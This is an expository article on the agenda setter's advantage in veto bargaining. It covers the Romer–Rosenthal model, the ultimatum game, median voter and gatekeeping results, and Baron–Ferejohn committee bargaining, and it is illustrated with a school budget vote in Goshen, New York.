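# The advantage of the agenda setter over a player who can only veto

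## Proposers, veto holders and the status quo

The agenda setter's advantage is what a player gains from being the only one who can write a proposal, when everyone else can accept or reject it but not change it. This situation is common in politics and in organisations. For example, a legislature sends a bill to a president, a government lays a treaty before a parliament that may not amend it, or a school board puts a budget to the voters. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, group these cases and several more under the name veto bargaining. The basic theory predicts that the proposer takes most of the gain, while a player who can only refuse often ends up about as well off as if nothing had changed.

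### A school budget in Goshen, New York

In May 2026 the school board in Goshen, New York, asked residents to approve a budget of about $101 million. They rejected it, 559 to 472. The board then proposed $101,033,650, which was $16,800 less. Skriloff (2026), in *Goshen Central School District faces cuts, if budget rejected again*, reported that a second rejection would automatically bring in a contingency budget, which could cut a further $1.6 million. Residents approved the revised budget in June, according to LaRocca (2026), in *5 Hudson Valley school budgets originally rejected now pass after revisions*.

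New York's Education Law, as published by the State Senate, sets this procedure. A board may put a year's budget to the voters no more than twice. If they vote no both times, the board adopts a fallback budget without their approval. That budget freezes the tax levy, the total the district raises in local tax (Zou, 2026, *Long Island school budget revote today*). Voters in Randolph, another New York district, voted no twice in the same spring, which left the district with an austerity budget for the 2026–27 school year (Post-Journal, 2026, *Randolph voters defeat budget in revote*).

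A *proposer* is a player who may put forward an option for decision. Goshen's board is a proposer and also an *agenda setter*, or setter, because it alone decides which budget goes to the vote. The residents are collectively a *veto holder* because the board cannot move away from the *status quo* without their consent. They have a pure veto because they cannot propose a budget.

Here, "status quo" means what happens if the veto holder refuses, which budget lawyers call the reversion. It need not resemble the present state of affairs. Goshen's revised budget of $101 million was 4.4 percent above the previous year's, which was roughly $96.8 million. If the board had made the full cut, the contingency budget would have been about $99.4 million. A resident deciding how to vote in June had to compare the board's $101 million with that $99.4 million, not with the previous year's budget.

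*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) provides the model behind most of this theory. It assumes that the law fixes the status quo and the setter cannot change it. This is only partly true in New York. According to the New York State Education Department's *Budgeting Handbook*, the fallback budget covers items named in statute plus whatever the board determines to be "ordinary contingent expenses", subject to a cap on the levy. The board therefore has some control over what happens if its proposal is rejected, a source of power that the basic model leaves out.

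### Ideal points and acceptance sets

A simplified town has three voters and a contingency budget of $98 million. The voters' *ideal points*, the levels of spending they like best, are $97 million, $100 million and $104 million. Their preferences are *single-peaked*, which means that each voter likes a budget less the further it is from their ideal point in either direction. Not everybody's preferences have this shape. A parent might like a generous school budget best but prefer a very small one to a middling one, because low taxes would let the family pay for a private school. Romer and Rosenthal think single-peaked preferences are likely where there are few private alternatives to public education.

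A voter's *acceptance set* contains every proposal that the voter likes at least as well as the status quo. If only distance from the ideal point matters, it is easy to compute. Write *q* for the status quo and *p* for the ideal point. The budget 2*p* − *q* is the mirror image of *q* on the far side of *p*, so the voter likes the two equally and prefers everything between them. The acceptance set therefore runs from *q* to 2*p* − *q* if *p* is above *q*, and from 2*p* − *q* to *q* if *p* is below, as Cameron and McCarty set out. For the three voters this gives:

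| Ideal point ($ million) | Acceptance set when the status quo is 98 |
|---|---|
| 97 | 96 to 98 |
| 100 | 98 to 102 |
| 104 | 98 to 110 |

The voter at 97 will agree only to cuts. A voter whose ideal point was 98 would reject any change. How fast dislike grows with distance does not matter, provided it grows at the same rate on both sides. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), a recent restatement of the model, uses squared distance and a status quo of zero, so the responder gains from any policy between zero and twice their ideal point.

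The last term is *surplus*, the total gain over the status quo that an agreement makes possible. In Goshen, it would be the combined value to the board and the residents of whatever the contingency budget would have cut, minus the extra tax the residents pay. Nobody can calculate that sum from the votes, so it is easier to see who gets the surplus when the players are dividing money.

### Dividing 100 dollars

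In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide 100 dollars in whole dollars, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so the surplus is the full 100 dollars. Economists solve the game by *backward induction*, which means finding the best choice at the last move, then using that answer to find the best choice at the move before.

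The responder moves last. Accepting an offer of *x* dollars gives the responder *x* and refusing gives 0, so the responder accepts any offer of 1 dollar or more. An offer of 0 leaves the responder indifferent, so the theorist has to pick a convention. Romer and Rosenthal let an indifferent voter vote yes and remark that the choice is unimportant. Here, the responder refuses an offer of 0. The proposer can work this out in advance. Offering 1 dollar leaves the proposer with 99, offering 2 leaves 98, and so on, so the proposer offers 1.

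The responder could do better by announcing beforehand that any offer under 40 will fail, but only if the proposer believes it. Once an offer of 1 dollar is on the table, rejecting it costs the responder a dollar and brings in nothing, so a proposer who is sure that the responder cares only about the money will ignore the threat. Game theorists call a set of strategies a *subgame perfect equilibrium* if each player's plan remains the best one from every point in the game onward, which rules out such threats. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the responder cares only about the money, and in the laboratory many people turn down low offers.

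The outcome changes if the responder gets 30 dollars by refusing, while the proposer still gets nothing. An offer of 20, which the responder would have accepted before, now fails. An offer of 31 succeeds, and the proposer keeps 69. The responder ends up with 31 dollars instead of 1, but the extra 30 come from the status quo, not from greater bargaining power. The surplus has shrunk to 70, and the responder still gets only one dollar of it. The prediction that the proposer takes nearly everything therefore applies to the surplus, not the total. A veto holder with a favorable status quo can do well even though the agreement adds almost nothing to their payoff.

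The same reasoning applies to Goshen's two votes. In June, a refusal would bring in the contingency budget, so a resident who cares only about the outcome votes for anything better. In May, the board and residents both know what would pass in June. Refusing in May would only let residents accept the same sort of budget a month later, so the second vote adds nothing to their power. Cameron and McCarty report a proof by the political scientist David Primo that repeated offers don't change the result, however many rounds there are and however patient either side is, as long as each side knows what the other wants.

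But Goshen's residents did refuse in May. This never happens in the model, because a setter who knows what will pass has no reason to write a budget that won't, so some assumption must have failed. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, lists what one has to specify before predicting anything about such a process: what the setter wants, what the voters want, the rules, whether voters look ahead or judge only the choice in front of them, and who knows what. The board may simply have misjudged the residents. Or some residents may have voted no in the hope of a better second offer, which *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) explains makes sense when the proposer is unsure of their preferences. The second budget was less than 0.02 percent smaller, but the board had also moved money from administration to teaching, and new state aid had brought the rise in the tax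 levy down from 3.06 to 2.8 percent. We can't tell from one district's vote which of these explanations is right.

### The median voter

Unlike the money game, which has a single responder, a town has thousands of voters. An older theory holds that under majority rule the outcome is the favourite of the median voter, whose ideal point has as many others above it as below. Duncan Black proved the central result in 1948. If all members of a committee have single-peaked preferences over options on one scale, the option at the median ideal point defeats every other by a simple majority.

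In the simplified town, the median voter is the one at 100. The voters at 97 and 100 prefer a budget of $100 million to anything larger, and the voters at 100 and 104 prefer it to anything smaller, so no other budget can beat it in a majority vote.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that the argument works only when choices differ along a single dimension, but Goshen's two budgets differed mainly in what the money was for. As a substitute, they prove that, under certain conditions, the mean voter's favourite cannot be beaten if a challenger needs a 64 percent majority.

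Another assumption matters more for agenda setting, because the median option can win only if somebody proposes it. *Duncan Black*, Vlek's set of lecture slides on the 1948 paper, describes the procedure Black had in mind, in which the committee votes on each motion against every other. Black wrote, "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions", in a passage reproduced in an online post titled *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*. Later writers usually filled this gap by imagining two candidates who compete for office and so both promise what the median voter wants.

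Romer and Rosenthal objected that many real decisions have no such competition. If only one body can make proposals, the median voter cannot hold out for the median budget, because nobody will offer it. Suppose the board of the simplified town proposes $101 million against the contingency budget of $98 million. The voters at 100 and 104 prefer 101 to 98, so the proposal passes two to one. A majority, the voters at 97 and 100, would have preferred 100 to 101, but 100 was not on the ballot. The worse the contingency budget is for the voters, the further above 100 the board can go.

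The voting rule also determines who can block a proposal. Most New York districts need a simple majority, but a district that wants to exceed the state's cap on its levy needs 60 percent, as Zou notes of Bayport-Blue Point on Long Island. In such a vote, any bloc of slightly more than 40 percent holds a veto.

### Proposing, refusing and keeping a subject off the agenda

McCarty (2000), in *Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining*, treats the right to propose and the right to refuse as separate powers, and remarks that little earlier work had clarified what each of them does. A player can have one without the other. The president in Cameron and McCarty's model, for example, can refuse a bill but cannot write one. The right to propose is most valuable to a player who holds it alone. In a committee where anyone may move an alternative, a member who can propose but cannot block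 gains little, because the next member can move something closer to the median.

*Gatekeeping* is the power to keep a subject off the agenda, so that the status quo stays. A veto can also preserve the status quo, but its holder decides after a proposal is made rather than before, and this difference in timing changes the outcome.

Suppose that voters play no role and a superintendent alone decides whether the school board can take up the budget. If the board doesn't take it up, spending is $98 million. The superintendent's ideal point is $100 million and the board's is $103 million. If the board can take up the budget, it will choose $103 million, which is further from the superintendent's ideal point than $98 million is, so the superintendent doesn't let it. Now suppose the superintendent can instead only veto the board's finished budget. The board knows that the superintendent would veto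 $103 million, but it can offer $101 million. The superintendent accepts because $101 million is closer to $100 million than $98 million is, and both do better than they did when the superintendent decided whether the board could act.

Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel reach the same conclusion through a formal analysis in *Gatekeeping*. They show that replacing a player's gatekeeping right with an ordinary veto could make some players better off and none worse off. They also surveyed government institutions and found that written gatekeeping rights were rare or nonexistent, although political scientists had routinely included them in their models. New York's school law contains something close to such a right. If residents reject the first budget, the board may adopt the fallback budget without holding a second vote. Between May and June, Goshen's board could therefore decide whether to put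 a budget to a second vote and what that budget would be.

Researchers have tested the theory in the laboratory and against public records. In an experiment, they set the status quo and pay the players in cash, so they know the exact surplus and can see who took it. School referendums and legislative votes involve much larger stakes, but researchers have to infer the ideal points of voters and legislators from how they voted.

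## The Romer–Rosenthal model of a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal

The setter in the 1978 model is an official who wants the largest possible budget. Romer and Rosenthal have in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may believe that schools deserve more money and may also enjoy running a large agency. An elected board fits this description less well because its members must seek reelection. Romer and Rosenthal reply that winning a seat takes so much time and money that perhaps only people who care strongly about the service will run.

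The official proposes one budget, and the residents vote on it once. If fewer than half vote yes, the status quo fixed by law takes effect. Everyone votes, nobody trades votes, and the official knows exactly what each voter wants. The official therefore looks for the largest budget that at least half the voters like at least as well as the status quo.

Romer and Rosenthal derive single-peaked preferences from simpler assumptions. Voters care about the public service and about what they can buy with their own money, and a larger budget gives them more of the service but leaves them less to spend. Each voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter prefers a balance of the two to an extreme and if each extra dollar of public spending achieves no more than the dollar before it.

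### Two propositions about the status quo

If the contingency budget is $98 million, the simplified town's three voters, who prefer budgets of $97 million, $100 million and $104 million, will accept at most $98 million, $102 million and $110 million respectively. A proposal needs two votes to pass, so a board that wants the largest possible budget proposes $102 million.

Both of Romer and Rosenthal's propositions describe how the budget the setter gets, *B*(*Q*), changes with the status quo *Q*. One status quo *dominates* another if no voter is worse off under it and at least one is better off. Proposition 1 is that if *Q*₀ dominates *Q*₁, and voters would approve some increase over each of them, then *B*(*Q*₀) ≤ *B*(*Q*₁). In words, a status quo that is worse for the voters never gives the setter a smaller budget. Anyone who prefers a proposal to the better status quo must also prefer it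 to the worse one, so whatever passed before still passes, and something larger may pass too. If the town's contingency budget falls from $98 million to $90 million, which all three voters like less, the board can get $110 million.

Voters often disagree about which of two fallback budgets is worse, in which case neither dominates. Proposition 2 covers this case, provided that the same tax rules apply to the status quo and to the proposals. Let *m* be the median ideal point. If *q*₁ < *q*₀ < *m*, then *B*(*q*₁) ≥ *B*(*q*₀), so lowering a status quo that is already below the median never reduces the approved budget. The proof uses the fact that when preferences are single-peaked, the middle one of three budgets can't be a voter's least favourite. Suppose a voter prefers a proposal larger than *q*₀ to *q*₀ itself. Since *q*₀ lies between *q*₁ and the proposal, the voter must like *q*₀ at least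 as much as *q*₁. The voter therefore also prefers the proposal to *q*₁, so the proposal loses no yes votes when the status quo falls to *q*₁.

Suppose the town cuts its contingency budget from $98 million to $97 million, which is exactly what the voter at 97 wants to spend. The voter at 100 will now accept up to $103 million instead of $102 million, so the board proposes $103 million and it passes. The voter at 97, who favoured the cut, ends up further from $97 million than before.

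The pattern reverses when the fallback is above the median voter's ideal point. If the contingency budget is $103 million, the voters at 97 and 100 will reject anything larger, and the board can do no better than keep that budget. Lowering the fallback to $100 million would then lower spending by the same amount, but lowering it further would raise spending again. A town that wanted the median voter's budget would set the fallback at that voter's ideal point, provided the drafters of the law knew what it was.

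Giving voters more apparent control can therefore leave them worse off. If the board may spend $98 million without a vote, it ends up with $102 million. If the town instead requires a vote on everything above $90 million, the board ends up with $110 million, and all three voters are further from their ideal points. If voters must approve every dollar of tax, the fallback is no tax and no schools. Voters will accept a much larger budget than they want to avoid that, so the setter can use the fallback as a threat. Oregon raised its very low school fallbacks in 1987, and Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the change sharply limited this threat.

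Under the median voter theory, the fallback should not affect spending. Romer and Rosenthal therefore proposed using Oregon's school budgets to test their model against that theory.

### The solution with one veto holder

With a single veto holder, the status quo *q*, the veto holder's ideal point *v* and the setter's ideal point *s* determine the outcome. If *s* is above *v* and both players care only about distance from their ideal points, the setter proposes the point in the veto holder's acceptance set that is closest to *s*.

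- If *q* is below *v*, the setter can go as high as 2*v* − *q*, the top of the acceptance set, so the outcome is the smaller of *s* and 2*v* − *q*.
- If *q* is between *v* and *s*, the veto holder will accept only something lower and the setter wants something higher. Nothing changes.
- If *q* is above *s*, both players want to come down. The veto holder would like to come down further than *s* but prefers *s* to the status quo, so the outcome is *s*.

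Cameron and McCarty prove a version of this result in which a legislature can also override the veto. Setting *v* = 50 and *s* = 90 gives:

| Status quo | Acceptance set | Outcome | Veto holder's distance from 50, before and after | Setter's distance from 90, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 | 50, 40 | 90, 0 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30, 30 | 70, 10 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 10, 10 | 50, 30 |
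| 60 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 10, 10 | 30, 30 |
| 95 | 5 to 95 | 90 | 45, 40 | 5, 0 |

When the status quo is 20 or 40, the setter gains a lot and the veto holder gains nothing. When it is 60, neither gains. But when it is 0 or 95, the veto holder does better than under the status quo, because the setter proposes its own ideal point, 90. At a status quo of 0, the veto holder would have accepted 100, and a setter who wanted the largest possible budget would have proposed it. So the common summary that a veto holder gets no more than the status quo is exact only if the veto holder would reject the setter's ideal point. How often that happens depends on how far apart the two ideal points are.

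Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2019), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, put the status quo at 0, the setter's ideal point at 1 and the veto holder's at *v*. The setter offers 0 if *v* is negative, 2*v* if *v* is between 0 and one half, and 1 if *v* is larger. The paper describes the setter as extracting all the surplus, which is a little loose because the veto holder can gain too. If *v* is 0.8, the setter gets its ideal outcome of 1, and the veto holder ends up 0.2 from its own ideal point instead of 0.8.

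This also distinguishes the model from the ultimatum game over 100 dollars, where the proposer always wants another dollar and every dollar comes from the responder. Cameron and McCarty note that the ultimatum game resembles veto bargaining only where the setter has to compromise, as it does here when the status quo is 20 or 40. Laboratory results from the ultimatum game therefore provide little evidence about the other cases.

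Between 10 and 50, each point by which the status quo falls moves the outcome one point closer to the setter's ideal. Below 2*v* − *s*, which is 10 in this example, a lower status quo no longer helps the setter.

The veto holder never refuses anything in these five cases, but the right to refuse moves the outcome to 80 or 60 in three of them. Without that right, the setter would choose 90 every time. Cameron and McCarty conclude that counting vetoes doesn't measure the power of a veto, since a president who never vetoes a bill may still have changed what Congress wrote.

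### Replacing a bridge

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect of a bad status quo with the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Building the new bridge means demolishing the old one, and a special tax covers the cost. The department wants to spend as much as it can, and three voters decide whether to accept its proposal.

They draw the voters' preferences as curves without numbers, but numbers make the argument easier to follow. Suppose that a new bridge of a voter's ideal size is worth 10 points to that voter, after tax. Voter A's ideal is a $4 million bridge, B's is $6 million and C's is $7 million. For each million above the ideal, A loses 1 point, B loses 4 and C loses 2. For each million below it, every voter loses 1 point. All three value the old bridge equally.

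| Value of the old bridge (points) | Most A accepts ($ million) | Most B accepts | Most C accepts | Approved spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 6.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

The worse the old bridge, the more the department can spend. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, the old bridge's value affects whether it is worth replacing but not the best size for the new one. When the old bridge is worth 2 points, two of the three voters approve a bridge for $11 million even though all three would rather have one for $7 million.

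The voter whose limit binds also changes, from B when the old bridge is good to A when it is mediocre and C when it is nearly useless. The economist William Niskanen, whose theory of budget-maximising bureaucrats inspired the model, treated people with middling demand as decisive. That is right in the simplified town, where all the voters' preferences are symmetric, but not here, because the most spending a voter will accept depends on how quickly they come to dislike extra spending as well as on their ideal point.

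One advantage of the setter's monopoly is that it always produces a decision. Suppose the old bridge is worth 9.1 points and anyone may propose a replacement. A and C prefer the old bridge to a $6 million one. A and B prefer the $6 million bridge to one costing $6.2 million. But B and C prefer the $6.2 million bridge to the old one, so every option loses to another and a committee could keep switching between them without reaching a decision. A single setter would propose a bridge costing slightly more than $6.2 million, and the vote on it would be final.

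A bridge lasts for decades, so this year's construction is part of the status quo the next time the department wants money. Barseghyan and Coate (2014), in *Bureaucrats, voters, and public investment*, add this durability to the model. The amount of the public good either settles above the level the voter would choose or alternates between two levels. In the 1978 model, a voter who approves an increase must have an ideal point above the status quo. Barseghyan and Coate show that this inference can fail when the good is durable, because the status quo can end up above the voter's long-run ideal.

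### Zero-base budgeting

While Romer and Rosenthal were writing, Congress was considering a bill to require that federal programmes be justified from scratch. The bill, S. 2925, would have ended the authorization of most programmes after five years unless Congress re-enacted them, according to a 1976 U.S. Senate hearing record. A later version passed the Senate 87 to 1 in 1978 (McMurtry 2002, *Federal Sunset Proposals*).

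The bill's supporters wanted to get rid of wasteful programmes. Romer and Rosenthal warned that the bill might instead strengthen the agencies by lowering the status quo to zero. If Congress wants a programme to continue and the agency controls the proposal, the agency can ask for more when the alternative is closure than when it is last year's budget. Romer and Rosenthal thought a fallback above zero would better control spending on important programmes.

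Romer and Rosenthal presented this as speculation beyond their formal model, and it depends on who writes the proposal. A congressional committee that reviews a programme carefully and drafts its own budget does not face a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They warned that Congress could be overwhelmed by the number of reviews and leave the drafting to the agencies.

Despite its name, President Carter's zero-base budgeting doesn't test the warning, because it changed how agencies argued for their budgets inside the executive branch, not what would happen if Congress turned a budget down. Carter (1978), in *Memorandum From the President on Zero-Base Budgeting*, reminded agencies that he had told them to adopt the method and called it useful for dividing money among programmes. Some agencies didn't start from zero. GAO's *Budget Formulation*, a report by the federal audit office, mentions minimum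 levels that were just percentages, and notes that the executive branch later dropped the method.

State sunset laws, under which an agency closes unless the legislature renews it, come closer. According to McMurtry, 36 states had passed such laws by 1982, and 12 of those had stopped using them by 1990, partly because the laws had closed fewer agencies than people expected. The model predicts few closures, since an agency can always offer something the legislature prefers to closure, but so does almost any theory in which legislators like their agencies. A proper test would compare the agencies' budgets before and after the laws took effect.

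### What the assumptions rule out

Rosenthal later wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Much of the setter's advantage comes from that structure.

Only one player can propose, so the median voter can't put $100 million on the ballot against the board's $102 million. Romer and Rosenthal compare the setter to a monopolist protected by barriers to entry. They leave open whether competition for the setter's position would restore the median voter's preferred budget or preserve some of the monopoly power.

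In the model, nobody can amend the board's proposal. Without this protection, the right to draft would give the board much less of an advantage. If a resident could move to cut the proposal from $102 million to $100 million, the cut would win by two votes to one, even if only the board could write the first draft.

In this model, the setter makes no second offer. Primo (2002) proved in *Rethinking Political Bargaining* that this assumption matters little when preferences are known. In the case above with a status quo of 20, a veto holder who refuses 80 stays at 20, which is 30 points from their ideal. If there were a second round, the setter would offer 80 again, which is also 30 points away, so the veto holder would gain nothing by waiting.

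Repeated dealings can increase the setter's power if many people vote. Dahm and Glazer (2012) argue in *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose* that the 1978 model understates that power because its setter cannot punish opponents. In their example, a leader proposes to tax each of 100 districts $10,000 and keep the whole million. In the following period the leader will impose the same tax but give 51 districts $10,001 each, enough to win a majority. Any legislator who votes no now will be left out of the 51. If the other 99 are voting yes, a single no vote does not stop the tax and loses the legislator a chance at the later payment, so all 100 can support a proposal that hurts them all. The threat works because no single vote decides the outcome, so it would not work on a lone veto holder, who could block the proposal.

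The model assumes that the setter knows what the voters want. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, point out that a budget-maximising setter who knows this would win every referendum with barely more than half the vote, because a larger majority would mean the setter could have asked for more money. Lopsided results and defeats are therefore evidence that setters don't know this much. Uncertainty also makes further votes valuable. According to Ladha and colleagues, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) argue in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* that if turnout is random and voters don't think ahead to the next vote, the setter should start with a high budget and lower it after each defeat. Voters who do think ahead have to consider what their votes will teach the setter, a problem that *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) analyses for committees.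 Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden show that hidden preferences can even give a veto holder almost everything they want.

In the 1978 model, the setter can't change the status quo. In the example with *v* = 50 and *s* = 90, a setter who could first lower the status quo from 40 to 20 would move the outcome from 60 to 80. This year's agreement also has no effect on next year's fallback in the model. *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) studies what happens when today's policy becomes tomorrow's status quo and nobody knows who will hold power then. A setter may then take less than it could get today if the future proposer and the future veto holder are likely to be on the same side, whether both favour reform or both oppose it.

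## Bargaining in committees: closed rules, open rules and repeated proposals

In the 1978 model, the same official makes every proposal. In a committee or legislature, a member who votes against one bill may get to write the next, and so has a reason to hold out for more. Baron and Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989) introduced the standard model of this bargaining. In the model, members divide a sum of money, so each wants all of it, and under the status quo nobody gets anything.

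### The price of a vote under a closed rule

A committee of *n* members, where *n* is odd, has one dollar to divide. Each round, a lottery picks one member to propose a division, and every member has the same chance of being picked. Under a *closed rule*, the members vote on the proposal without amending it. If a majority accepts, the game ends. Otherwise, a new round begins. A dollar received one round later is worth only *δ* dollars now, where *δ*, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1.

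Squintani, in *Models of Elections*, a set of lecture slides, solves the game by working out the price of a vote. Let *v* be what a member expects at the start of a round, before the lottery. A member who helps to defeat a proposal expects *v* one round later, which is worth *δv* now. This is the member's *continuation value*, and the member accepts any offer at least that large. The proposer needs (*n* − 1)/2 votes besides their own, so they offer *δv* to that many members, chosen at random, and nothing to the rest. That leaves the proposer with

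1 − *δv*(*n* − 1)/2.

A member wins the lottery with probability 1/*n* and then keeps this amount. A member who loses it has an even chance of receiving *δv* and otherwise gets nothing. Therefore

*v* = (1/*n*)[1 − *δv*(*n* − 1)/2] + [(*n* − 1)/*n*](*δv*/2).

The two terms in *δv* cancel, which leaves *v* = 1/*n*. The proposer's share is then

1 − *δ*(*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

| Members | *δ* | Proposer's share | Each partner's share | Partners | Members who get nothing |
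|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.009 | 50 | 50 |
| 101 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.010 | 50 | 50 |

Under the formula, the proposer's share falls as the committee grows, although Squintani's slides state that it rises. The ratio of the proposer's share to a partner's does rise. When *δ* is 1, the proposer gets twice as much as a partner in a committee of 3, and 51 times as much in a committee of 101.

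A partner in the large committee accepts about a cent because she can expect no more by refusing. If she refuses, she has a 1 in 101 chance of being drawn as the next proposer and nearly an even chance of getting nothing. Majority rule therefore helps the proposer in two ways. The proposer can leave out almost half the members, and the others accept small shares because they fear the next proposer will leave them out.

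The formula assumes stationarity, meaning that members behave the same way in every round, whatever has happened before. Squintani's slides show that without this assumption, any division of the dollar can be an equilibrium if there are at least five members and *δ* is above (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* − 1)), which is 0.515 for a committee of 101. Suppose the members expect an equal split. If a proposer asks for more, a majority votes no and the next proposer gives the offender nothing. Anyone who fails to carry out the punishment is punished next. The formula is therefore a prediction about members who can't organise such retaliation, and a legislature with disciplined parties might be able to.

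### Amendments

Under an *open rule*, a second lottery picks another member before the vote. That member can second the proposal, which sends it to a vote, or offer an amendment. The proposer has to satisfy this member without knowing in advance who it will be.

Squintani solves the case of three members. If *δ* is above about 0.73, the proposer makes an attractive offer to one partner and hopes that the lottery picks that partner. Half the time it picks the other member, who replaces the proposal with one that gives the original proposer nothing. When *δ* is 0.9, the proposer asks for 0.64 of the dollar but has an expected payoff of only 0.40, compared with a guaranteed 0.70 under the closed rule.

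If *δ* is below 0.73, delay reduces the dollar's value so much that the proposer offers both other members enough to second the proposal. With *δ* at 0.5, the proposer keeps half the dollar and gives each of the others a quarter. Under the closed rule, the proposer would keep 0.83 of the dollar and give one member nothing.

In larger committees, the original analysis missed a distinction. Baron and Ferejohn assumed that a member who would vote for a proposal would also second it. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, point out that seconding costs more. A member who seconds gives up the chance to amend, and so to become the proposer. A member who votes yes on a proposal that someone else has seconded gives up only a fresh lottery. The proposer can therefore pay a few members the high price for seconding and buy the remaining votes cheaply. For 51 members, Britz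 and Gersbach calculate:

| *δ* | Proposer's share, closed rule | Proposer's share, open rule | Members paid enough to second | Members paid only enough to vote yes | Average delay under open rule (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.755 | 0.47 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| close to 1 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 7 | 18 | 6.1 |

The open rule widens the coalition to the whole committee when members are very impatient. When they are patient, the coalition is still a bare majority of 26 members, but the proposer's share is about half what it would be under the closed rule. The number of members given a large enough share to second the proposal is then close to the square root of *n*. Baron and Ferejohn had predicted 25 such members and an average delay of one round.

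Delay can cancel the benefit of a fairer division. With *δ* at 0.5, the dollar has lost two-thirds of its value on average by the time anyone receives it. The proposer's expected payoff falls from 0.755 under the closed rule to 0.096 under the open rule. Every other member's falls slightly, from 0.0049 to 0.0047, so a right to amend can hurt even the members it might seem to protect. Britz and Gersbach suggest letting a small, representative committee bargain under an open rule and then putting its decision to the full legislature under a closed rule. They don't rule out other stationary equilibria with different delays, but Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found longer delays and more equal divisions under an open rule in the laboratory.

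### Who may propose next

A vote is expensive if the voter has good prospects after a refusal, and those prospects depend on who will make the next proposal.

If the committee needs unanimity and every member still has an equal chance of proposing, the proposer has to give *δ*/*n* to each of the other *n* − 1 members and keeps 1 − *δ*(*n* − 1)/*n*. When *δ* is 1, the proposer keeps 1/*n*, the same share every member expected before the proposer was chosen.

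If one member makes every proposal and the committee still needs unanimity, each of the others receives only their continuation value in every round, so *v* = *δv*. When *δ* is below 1, the only solution is *v* = 0. Every member can still block the agreement, but the permanent proposer takes the whole dollar. Equal division under unanimity therefore depends on the members' chances to propose as well as on their vetoes.

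Knowing the order of proposers in advance can have an equally strong effect. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes three legislators who divide a dollar by majority rule. Alice proposes first, Bob second and Carol third, and delay costs nothing. If all three proposals fail, each legislator receives a fixed default payment, say 20 cents for Alice, 30 for Bob and 50 for Carol.

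In the last round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 20 cents, because it is cheaper than Bob's, and keep 80. In the second round, Bob would also buy Alice's vote for 20 cents and keep 80, leaving Carol with nothing. Since Carol would get nothing if the first proposal failed, Alice can propose to keep the whole dollar in the first round, and Carol votes for it.

Carol has the largest default payment and the last chance to propose. These apparent strengths make her too expensive for Bob, and his plan to exclude her lets Alice take everything. The calculation is difficult for players, and in the three-round games that Agranov and colleagues ran in the laboratory, first proposers averaged less than half the prize.

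### A veto holder with and without a turn to propose

Eyal Winter analysed bargaining with veto players in 1996. The method above is enough to solve a small example in which three members divide a dollar by majority rule, *δ* is 0.9, and one member is a veto holder whose vote any majority needs.

Suppose first that all three have an equal chance of proposing. Let *a* be what the veto holder expects at the start of a round, and *b* what each of the other two expects. If the veto holder wins the lottery, they need one more vote, which costs 0.9*b*. If one of the others wins, that member has to buy the veto holder's vote for 0.9*a*, and the third member gets nothing. This gives

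*a* = (1/3)(1 − 0.9*b*) + (2/3)(0.9*a*).

The first proposal always passes, so *a* + 2*b* = 1. This gives *a* = 11/15, or about 0.73, and *b* = 2/15, or about 0.13. The veto holder keeps 0.88 of the dollar when proposing and receives 0.66 when someone else proposes. Without a veto, the same member would expect a third of the dollar.

Now suppose that only the other two can propose. Every proposal gives the veto holder only a continuation value, so *v* = 0.9*v*, and *v* is zero. The other two expect half a dollar each. The veto holder can still block every proposal, but blocking one only leads to another round with the same offer.

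In the first case, the others gave the veto holder 0.66 because it might have refused and then made its own proposal. A member who had no veto and could never propose would also expect zero, so a veto without the right to propose adds nothing in this game.

The same equations work for any chance of proposing, if the other two members share the remainder equally:

| Veto holder's chance of proposing in each round | Expected share when *δ* = 0.9 | Expected share when *δ* = 0.99 |
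|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 percent | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 10 percent | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| One third | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 100 percent | 1 | 1 |

As players discount the future less, even a small chance of proposing brings the veto holder closer to the whole dollar, because they lose little by refusing offers until their turn comes. Patience doesn't help a veto holder who can never propose. When *δ* is 0.99, a rule that let the veto holder propose once in a hundred rounds would be worth a third of the dollar to them.

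The prediction that the veto holder gets zero requires delay to reduce the value of an agreement. If *δ* is exactly 1, every value of *v* satisfies *v* = *δv*, so the equation no longer determines what the veto holder gets. As in the ultimatum game, the prediction covers only the surplus and assumes that the veto holder cares only about money.

### An agenda setter who proposes in real time

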